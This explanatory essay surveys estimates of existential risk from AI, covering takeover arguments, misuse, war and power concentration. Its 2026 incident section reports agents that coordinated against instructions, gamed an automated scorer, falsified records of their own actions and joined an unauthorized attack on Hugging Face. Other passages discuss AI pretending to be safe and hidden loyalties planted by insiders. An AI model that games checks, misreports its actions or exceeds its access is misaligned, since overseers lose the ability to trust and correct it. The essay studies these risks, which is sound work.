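Carlsmith gave the claim about difficulty a probability of only 40 percent because a system does not have to be perfectly aligned (have goals that match what people intend) as long as it behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and liability and public anger to discourage companies from releasing doubtful systems. But a system might pretend to be safer than it was, or competition might push companies to release it anyway.

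If those obstacles to safety do exist, he thought serious harm was more likely than not, because some developers would be less careful than others. He still hoped that earlier, smaller incidents would prompt people to act. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the loss of all human power, though "things are looking dire" by the time AI has caused that much damage.

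Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the total. Low and high estimates for each claim gave totals ranging from about 1 to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, but he did not give new figures for the six claims.

The estimate also depends on when someone makes it. An analyst who now regarded the first two claims as certain but kept Carlsmith's other figures would get 9.9 percent. The other figures should probably change too, because if powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers have less time to learn how to align them, and something has more years to go wrong before the deadline.

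### Whether six steps bias the answer downward

Critics object that long chains like this one make almost anything look unlikely. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the criticism seriously and describes three ways it might apply to his estimate.

People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. If someone never goes above 80 percent, their estimate for a chain of three claims can be at most 51 percent, for a chain of six 26 percent, and for a chain of twelve only 7 percent. They could lower their estimate of the risk merely by describing it in more detail.

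People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then regulation, testing and early warnings have all failed, which is evidence that later attempts to regain control may fail too. If this evidence raised Carlsmith's fourth figure from 65 to 80 percent and his fifth from 40 to 60, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1 to 9.5 percent.

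Finally, a takeover could happen even if one of the claims were false. Scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives, or a system that doesn't have all three properties might seek power. Carlsmith therefore considers the product of his probabilities a lower bound for takeover by 2070 and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

He replies that shorter chains have the opposite weakness, because someone who estimates the risk of takeover in one step may overlook how many things have to go wrong. A bias in one method also does not prove that another method is better, and some events really do require many conditions. He restated the argument with three claims, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. Restating it in terms of survival, he got about 95 percent.

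These checks are weaker than they look, because Carlsmith deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions and admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six claims. A better test would give different versions to people who had never seen the argument. His reply does show that critics can't reject a low estimate just because it has many steps. They should say which of the six figures is too low, and why.

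*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a precondition that Carlsmith does not list separately: some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system without this knowledge would find it hard to limit its good behavior to tests.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity could survive and find four main ways:

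- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They calculate it for several imaginary people:

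| | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

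The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Destruction requires all four layers to fail, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high.

Cappelen and colleagues think strong optimism is unjustified because every layer faces a serious difficulty. A technical plateau looks unlikely because AI research is attracting so much money and talent. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country would gain by breaking it. Alignment is difficult if AI systems and humans compete for resources, or if humans try to control systems that have their own goals.

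Cappelen and colleagues argue that oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. A 0.1 percent chance of failure per year adds up to about 5 percent over 50 years and 86 percent over 2,000. This assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, but better AI might also improve oversight. They reply that safety would sometimes fall behind as new abilities appeared, and that developers would use any extra safety to justify building more powerful systems. This reply is plausible as long as AI keeps advancing, but less convincing for a distant future in which the technology has matured.

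Listing the ways to survive makes people who dismiss the risk say why they expect things to go well. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50 percent can keep the risk below 5 percent only by giving alignment and oversight together a more than 90 percent chance of working if neither plateau occurs. But a list of survival stories is not evidence against any of them. The list may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues accept that an analyst could add a fifth category for other ways to survive, which would lower the estimated risk.

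The approach also changes how one should think about ordinary accidents, because one that frightened the public could lead to a ban and so prevent a later takeover. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety measure that saves a small city from an AI system. Because the city survives, nobody stops the research, and a later system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may barely change the chance of a ban. They suggest preparing to make political use of accidents and near misses when they happen.

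### How the choice of steps moves the result

Although one method starts from disaster and the other from survival, both multiply a series of conditional probabilities to get the chance of disaster, so the multiple-stage objection applies to both. Someone so uncertain that they answered every question with 50 percent would get a 1.6 percent chance of disaster from Carlsmith's six claims, 6.25 percent from the four survival stories, and 12.5 percent from Carlsmith's three-claim version. The highest estimate is eight times the lowest only because it involves fewer questions, since the person knows the same amount about AI in each case.

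The number of steps matters less when the probability assigned to each step is close to 100 percent. A person who gives every step toward disaster a 90 percent probability gets an overall probability of 53 percent with six steps, 66 percent with four and 73 percent with three.

The estimate also depends on how the steps are worded. Carlsmith's third and fourth claims together roughly correspond to the failure of alignment in Cappelen and colleagues' model. His figures for the two, 40 and 65 percent, multiply to 26 percent, which implies a 74 percent chance that alignment succeeds. A reader might find both figures reasonable but, when asked directly whether alignment will succeed, put the chance at only 40 percent. Replacing the two figures with the resulting 60 percent chance of failure raises the total from 5.1 to about 12 percent. The reader would then have to decide which answers to trust,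 and noticing this conflict may be the most useful result of trying both methods.

The published totals are also estimates of different events. Carlsmith considers the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They treat cases in which AI systems rule but leave people free in their private lives as survival, although Carlsmith's definition could include them.

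### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents had to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof, but some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what happened for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. They organized large joint projects to fool the test's automated scorer, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

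The incident had features of both kinds of danger. The faulty tasks and the shared software that let the agents communicate were ordinary faults, and many copies of a few models reacted to them in similar ways, as expected when systems share a model. But the agents also worked around obstacles. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions and succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it went beyond their task. One agent quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation, however, judged the plan malicious and refused to take part.

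For an estimate of takeover risk, the incident is evidence that AI systems will gain unauthorized access when it helps them toward some other goal, and it confirms that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission. It provides little support for the later steps in Carlsmith's chain. The agents were trying to get a passing score, the damage was far below $1 trillion, and activity dropped as their runs ended. Nobody has shown that they would have tried to keep control of anything afterward. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigations of such incidents should establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

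The investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. A later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software as human and obscures other important issues. His caution is fair, but the case for takeover risk depends on what the agents did, whatever word describes it. The incidents have also prompted some correction of the kind Carlsmith hoped for. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported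 slowing some of their training to improve safety.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its current models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They also questioned the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz notes. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

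Whether the review's finding of low risk applies to later models depends on why the risk is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of being capable of a takeover, a 30 percent chance of being misaligned if it is capable, and a 50 percent chance of getting past its safeguards if it is both. The risk is then 0.15 percent. If a later model is certainly capable and the other two probabilities are unchanged, the risk is 15 percent. The review is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026 but provides little evidence about their successors.

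Those successors may come quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Carlsmith had identified automated AI development as one way capabilities could grow too fast for people to learn from their mistakes. If limited capability no longer protects people, safety will depend on alignment and oversight. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

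## Deliberate misuse and war

In misuse, an AI system helps the people who run it pursue harmful goals, whereas in an AI takeover it works against them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to do something harmful, against the intent of its developer.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts reckless deployment as misuse even when the people responsible intend no harm. That definition would include many ordinary accidents, so an analyst who wants to add up the risks from different pathways should count only intended harm as misuse.

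Lowering the risk of takeover can raise the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that people can carry out a plan with AI only if the AI reliably follows their orders. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, although in principle alignment need not do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of taking over, and that the chance of catastrophic misuse is 4 percent if alignment succeeds and 1 percent if it fails. Raising the chance of successful alignment from 50 to 80 percent cuts the takeover risk from 5 to 2 percent but raises the misuse risk from 2.5 to 3.4 percent. Better alignment is still worth having in this example, but anyone who revises one risk estimate has to revise the other.

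### Small groups and states

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon worries slightly more about individuals and small groups using biological or chemical weapons than about governments using them. Terrorist groups have less to lose than governments, which have to fear retaliation and keep their own populations from getting sick. Fearon thinks that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

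Such groups have mostly lacked experts, laboratories and money. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that a capable AI system could make up for much of this. The system would only have to be good enough for the task, so safeguards on the most advanced models delay misuse only until weaker, more widely available models become good enough too. Governments could use the delay to prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks.

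Even if AI helps someone make a dangerous substance, they may still be unable to produce and deliver it on a large scale, and Fearon notes that larger operations are easier to detect. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin (2024) compares eight weapons technologies and considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most urgent, because AI can help with them mainly through software. Autonomous drones also require factories and military procurement, which take longer. Governments can use AI for defense too, and they have far more resources than a terrorist cell. Martin considers it unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

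### From mass death to a permanent loss

An attack could kill a large part of humanity without being an existential catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND describes how his team tried to work out how AI could cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate. The team still considered pandemics a plausible route to extinction, but to cause it, the attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

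Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after society had collapsed.

Human attackers would struggle with the first and last of these. Most of them want something from the world, such as territory or revenge, and Martin sees less reason to expect a human to want everyone dead. A terrorist group also needs food and electricity, so it might well collapse along with its victims. It could leave an autonomous AI system to kill the survivors, but the case would then differ from an AI takeover only in that humans started it.

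*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND studied only nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these. The objection is stronger when the threat is a superintelligent system than when it is a group using AI to build a familiar kind of weapon.

Misuse is more likely to end in irreversible collapse than in extinction. In one of Martin's scenarios, a terrorist cell releases an engineered virus that kills more than half of humanity, and many of the survivors still know how to do it again. If rebuilding takes 200 years and the chance of another such attack is 0.1 percent a year, the survivors have an 82 percent chance of finishing without one. At 1 percent a year, that chance falls to 13 percent. Weapons that remain easy to make therefore lower Q in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the probability that humanity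 avoids a permanent endpoint. However, a collapse might destroy the computers and laboratories that made the weapons easy to build.

Misuse could also lead to permanent disempowerment if someone used AI to seize a state, which is a matter of power concentration.

### War as a separate pathway

AI can help cause a war in which nobody uses it, by changing the incentives of the people who decide whether to fight. For example, a government might attack with the weapons it already has because it fears what a rival's AI will be able to do in two years.

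Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat among the catastrophes that human decisions could cause. He scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for the chance that it would be existential if it happened:

| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China fight with AI-developed weapons worse than nuclear ones | 4 | 9 |
| A false alarm from an AI monitoring system sets off a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
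| Terrorists and other small groups gain cheap weapons of mass destruction | 5 | 8 |

The scores for war and terrorism are nearly the same, and Martin says they come from intuition. His stronger argument is that, historically, great wars have happened repeatedly and new technology has often made them more destructive, so the possibility of such a war isn't speculative.

A nuclear war would probably not cause extinction by itself. Vermeer's team thought that some people would survive even if all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads went off. A war would have to involve something worse than nuclear weapons, or leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Martin considers the use of such weapons the most doubtful part of his first scenario, because a weapon that might kill everyone has little military value. But governments sometimes invest in weapons of uncertain use, as the Soviet Union did with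 its biological weapons program.

### How AI could make war more likely

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing to build superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war or losing control of the AI. The paper gives three main reasons why war could become more likely.

One risk is that states will automate nuclear decisions. As AI speeds up warfare, leaders will have less time to think and may be tempted to let AI decide whether to launch. Several countries have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and the idea might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. AI might decide more rationally than frightened people, but it might also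 miss things that people grasp intuitively or be deceived by an enemy.

Brundage calls the worst result a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other and do great harm before anyone understood what was happening. The exchanges canceled trades after the crash, but nobody could cancel a missile strike. A flash war resembles an accident more than other wars do, because the important human decision is to hand control to the automated systems, perhaps years before the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that automation might instead make some military decisions more precise and considered.

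Uncertainty and fear can lead to war even when a deal would spare both sides the losses. Fearon gave a well-known explanation in 1995 of why countries fight anyway, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies to AI using two imaginary countries. Suppose Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville, and in a war each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the value of whatever they are fighting over. Strongland can then expect to gain 70 percent of that value by fighting, and Weakville 10 percent. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave Strongland between 70 and 90 percent.

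The deal fails if they disagree about who is stronger. If Weakville believes it has an even chance of winning, it will hold out for at least 40 percent while Strongland insists on 70. AI makes such disagreements more likely, according to Rendall and colleagues, because governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes and missiles, and the tests that measure them are imprecise. A cyberattack might even have crippled one side's forces without that side knowing.

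Fearon sees a possible benefit in the same uncertainty. A government that suspects hackers have penetrated its systems will have less confidence in any complex operation, including an attack. If both sides are about equally vulnerable, this could mildly favor peace.

The deal can also fail when both sides agree about who is stronger but expect the balance to change. Suppose Weakville knows that in a year it will be unable to resist at all. Strongland can offer it 20 percent today, but nothing will stop Strongland from taking that back later. Weakville may then prefer to fight now for an expected 10 percent. Superintelligence could create this problem on a large scale if AI improved itself so quickly that one country gained a decisive lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if only the United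 States had superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this fear would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan would be especially dangerous because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

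### Whether deterrence would survive

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A rival with better AI would still risk nuclear retaliation, just as a rival with more tanks would.

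To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defense. A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If the attack had 1,000 essential steps that each worked 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that they all worked would be 37 percent. The defender could lower that chance by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a missile shield, the defender could get around it by delivering its weapons in some other way.

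Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

Others think Fearon underestimates superintelligence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people asking whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that we can't have a meaningful discussion about policy if we assume AI could have any ability consistent with physics. His objection to the method is fair, but it does not make such abilities improbable.

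The two sides are closer on the risk of war than on what AI could do. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he also worries about mutual fear in a crisis and about the arms race that would follow if AI weakened deterrence. The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. Countermeasures such as new submarines take years, whereas Brundage expects AI could change the military balance within weeks or months.

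The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the advantage of being first is so great that deterrence gives way to "preemption". Here the word means releasing an unfinished, unsafe AI system before a rival does, rather than its usual sense of attacking an enemy who is about to attack. This kind of preemption adds more to the risk of takeover than to the risk of war.

An article in Lawfare argues that the race would disappoint its winner, who would not rule the world if deterrence survived and would be in danger along with everyone else if it failed.

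### An obedient system in an unjust war

Suppose a government orders an AI system to plan and run an invasion. The system carries out the order, and the war turns nuclear and kills hundreds of millions of people. This is not a case of misalignment, because the system did what the government told it to do.

Under Google DeepMind's definition, whether the invasion involved misuse depends on what the developer allowed. If the company had forbidden military use, the government misused the system. If the company built the system for the army and approved of the invasion, there was no misuse, even if the war was unjust. Martin would count both cases as misuse, because human decisions were the main cause.

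*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines "structural risk" as harm in which no single agent is at fault. An unprovoked invasion does not fit, because the invader is at fault. If the developer supported the invasion, it is not misuse under these definitions either.

The structural label fits better if the government attacked because it expected a rival to overtake it. If almost any leader would have done the same, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural explanation applies, although the leader is still responsible for the decision.

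With a separate category for war, analysts can estimate the risk without first settling these questions. They can count a catastrophe as war if it follows from a government's decision to fight, and as misuse of AI if a group outside government carries out the attack. Secretly releasing a pathogen in a city would then count as war if a rival state did it and as misuse if a cult did. Attacks by groups with unclear ties to a government will still be hard to classify.

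The analyst also has to subtract the wars that would have happened anyway. If the chance of a nuclear war this century were 10 percent without advanced AI and 13 percent with it, AI would add 3 percentage points, even if AI systems fought in all of those wars. If AI also made the wars more destructive, that would add further risk. AI could instead reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues note that it might help countries monitor arms control agreements and make binding promises, which Strongland could not do.

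## Concentration of power in few hands

Power concentration means that a small group gains control that others can no longer check. This can happen even if the AI does exactly what its operators want. Someone who uses AI to seize a country usually wants to rule it, and so has reasons to keep most of its people alive, but those people lose the ability to restrain whoever is in charge.

### What counts as concentration

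Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe power as the ability to get the outcomes one favors even when others resist. They count a case as extreme only if AI helps one person or a small group acquire power, that person or group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it.

Power is concentrated in this sense when checks such as courts and legislatures stop working, so inequality alone does not meet the definition. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* points out that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2 percent of US economic output, or $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk has roughly $700 billion. Someone that rich can buy a lot of influence, but courts can still rule against him and legislatures can still tax him.

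Market share is also a poor measure of power. A company that sells most of the world's AI chips can charge high prices, but its government can still forbid sales to certain countries. A president with an army of obedient robots might have no market share. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) offers a better test for companies: whether people affected by a decision can understand it, negotiate, switch providers or have it reviewed. For a state, the test could be whether citizens can find out what their rulers are doing and remove them.

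Even unchecked power is not automatically a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki want anyone who claims it would be one to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Whether it is catastrophic also depends on scale. A coup in the United States would directly disempower about 4 percent of the world's people and leave the rest with their own governments, though it could be a step toward something much larger.

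### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and officials to run the state, and any of these people can refuse or stall. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because most people will not carry out orders they find too inhumane. An AI system that reliably followed orders would remove this limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 80 percent chance of cooperating. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1 percent. If AI reduces the number needed to three, the chance rises to about 51 percent.

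In practice, commanders watch one another and want to be on the winning side. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. The need for cooperation is therefore an imperfect check on plotters, but they still have to worry about it.

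AI could replace both the people who fight and the people who watch the population. Amodei gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through so much material, but AI could transcribe it all and work out which citizens are disloyal.

Ordinary workers have leverage because rulers need what they produce. A general strike can bring down a government, but it would achieve little if machines ran the factories and power stations. Anyone running a large organization also has to convince many workers that what it does is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A chief executive with an AI workforce would have far fewer people to convince, and fewer who could warn the public.

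### Seizing power with AI

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They considered AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They thought that heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects were the most likely to attempt a coup, and that even established democracies could be vulnerable. They identified three risk factors.

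**AI loyal to one leader.** An army might train its AI systems to obey the president instead of the law. If the president then ordered them to surround the parliament, they would do it, whereas some human soldiers might refuse. This danger is fairly easy to foresee, because a legislature can ask whom a weapon obeys before funding it. Governments could require developers to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, or require several officials to approve important actions. But a government that feared a war might deploy the systems before deciding on such safeguards.

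Someone inside an AI company could train a system to have a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly served them while appearing to work normally. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army could eventually buy one. Each new generation would also give auditors another chance to find the loyalty. If each audit independently had a 30 percent chance of finding it, the loyalty would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving five audits. That calculation fails if the auditors rely on AI with the same hidden loyalty, so independent auditors with their own tools are important.

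**Exclusive access.** AI companies already use some models they have not released. If one company's AI became much better than everyone else's, the few people who controlled it could use it to plan a coup or hack into an army's weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a group outside government could build an automated army from scratch.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson distinguished between taking over an existing army and "self-built hard power", which means building one's own armed forces and economic strength. He also described a slower route, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power.

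Developers' policies forbid their models to help with illegitimate concentration of power. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that depends on the user's nationality or language. It cites some evidence that language could matter, from a study of eight models that generally favored democratic values but became more favorable toward authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. Consistent refusals would make a coup harder for an ordinary customer, but would do much less to stop a company's own leaders, who could train a version that doesn't refuse.

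This pathway is open to some doubt because mature democracies have almost never had coups, and a coup by machines would first require an army to hand over much of its force to them. But past plotters needed many people, so the historical record is weaker evidence about a world where plotters don't.

Measures against one kind of plotter can help another. Closer government supervision of AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. Sharing the best models widely would make access to them less exclusive, but it would also give terrorists better tools unless the safeguards held.

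### Gaining power by owning AI

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Democratic governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers produce more and pay more tax. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have more reason to please the companies than the voters.

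*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares governments that live on AI revenue with those that live on oil revenue and don't depend much on their citizens' work. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend a lot on their citizens but give them little say in how they are governed. A government that lived on AI revenue might also keep people comfortable without listening to them. The paper recommends introducing a tax on AI use while governments still have an incentive to do so.

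Elections could continue while power concentrates. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a future United States in which the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

Hadshar's article uses an invented scenario to show how this might work. A president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60 percent of the computing power behind US AI. A powerful council relies on AI systems that secretly favor the company, and its economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause a collapse and let China overtake the country. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the merging companies, and are told that the merger is in the national interest, and the president's proposal fails.

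In an extreme case, a company might outgrow the rest of the world economy. Suppose a company starts with 1 percent of world output, which is more than any company earns today, and grows by 50 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. It would have half of world output after about 12 years and 99 percent after about 24. At 10 percent growth, reaching half would take 70 years. The company would have to keep its lead the whole time, and selling its AI to others would help them grow faster.

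Wealth gives owners unchecked power only if they also gain control of the state or no longer need one. Even a company worth trillions needs a state to enforce its contracts and protect its data centers, and that state can tax it or take it over. This pathway is hard to separate from seizure, because rich owners could pay for a coup and coup leaders could use their power to get rich. Such a case could be classified by the step that removed the last effective check.

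### Signs of concentration in 2025 and 2026

A few companies control most of the hardware that AI runs on. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of AI computing power. These companies also depend on one another. Nvidia designs chips but relies on TSMC to make them, so neither controls the whole supply.

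Spending on data centers has given the largest technology companies more political influence. Amodei says this spending accounts for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the companies' interests to the government's. He thinks the effects are already visible in the companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's opposition to AI regulation. Amodei heads Anthropic and has argued for regulation, so he is a participant in these disputes.

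Amodei also considers AI companies a possible threat, though a smaller one than the Chinese government or democratic governments that misuse AI. Some of the companies have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users and could try to manipulate them. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can control such companies. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated, "almost by accident".

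He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Such promises could help employees and journalists notice violations, but someone outside the company would still need the power to enforce them.

There is also evidence against concentration. Several companies compete to build the best AI, and millions of people use their products. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's permission. As long as open-weight models stay nearly as good as the best ones, no company can cut its critics off from capable AI.

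Cheap access to AI protects people from concentrated power less than it seems to. A company could offer AI to everyone and still keep almost all the profit, and running an open-weight model on a large scale would still require scarce chips. An owner who can run millions of copies of a better model would also have far more power than a citizen with a good chatbot.

### Existing inequality and rival powers

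Some people object that power is already concentrated. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men together have around $1 trillion. 80,000 Hours replies that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no country produces more than a quarter of world output. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that other countries and corporations could check the US government even when it was most dominant, after the Cold War. A dominant power that nobody could check would be new.

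The objection does show that dictatorships, like wars, add to the risk from AI only if AI creates them or makes them worse. This includes any dictatorship that survives only because AI lets the ruler do without people's help.

Another objection is that rivals will stop anyone from getting too far ahead, since most powerful people would lose out if a single group took control. But they might not have time. Suppose the leading AI company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable. If AI starts to improve itself and capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Amodei worries about a runaway advantage of this kind. It may never happen, since self-improvement could be slow or soon reach a limit, which would let competitors catch up.

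Rivalry between countries would also do little to protect people from their own governments. Amodei imagines several powers, each with advanced AI, that cannot defeat one another but can all repress their own populations. Preventing this would require checks within each country, such as courts and legislatures with enough expertise to supervise the government's AI systems.

### Whether good rulers would make it harmless

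If the people in charge had good values, concentrated power might do little harm. AI could make everyone rich, and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to censor or imprison their opponents. Some might have taken power reluctantly, to end a dangerous race between developers.

The main difficulty is that ruthless people are more likely than others to seize power. Suppose 2 percent of the people who could seize power are ruthless, and that half of them would do it, compared with 1 percent of the others. About half of those who seized power would then be ruthless, roughly 25 times their share of the original group. The problem may be smaller when power builds up through ownership, since some owners never set out to rule.

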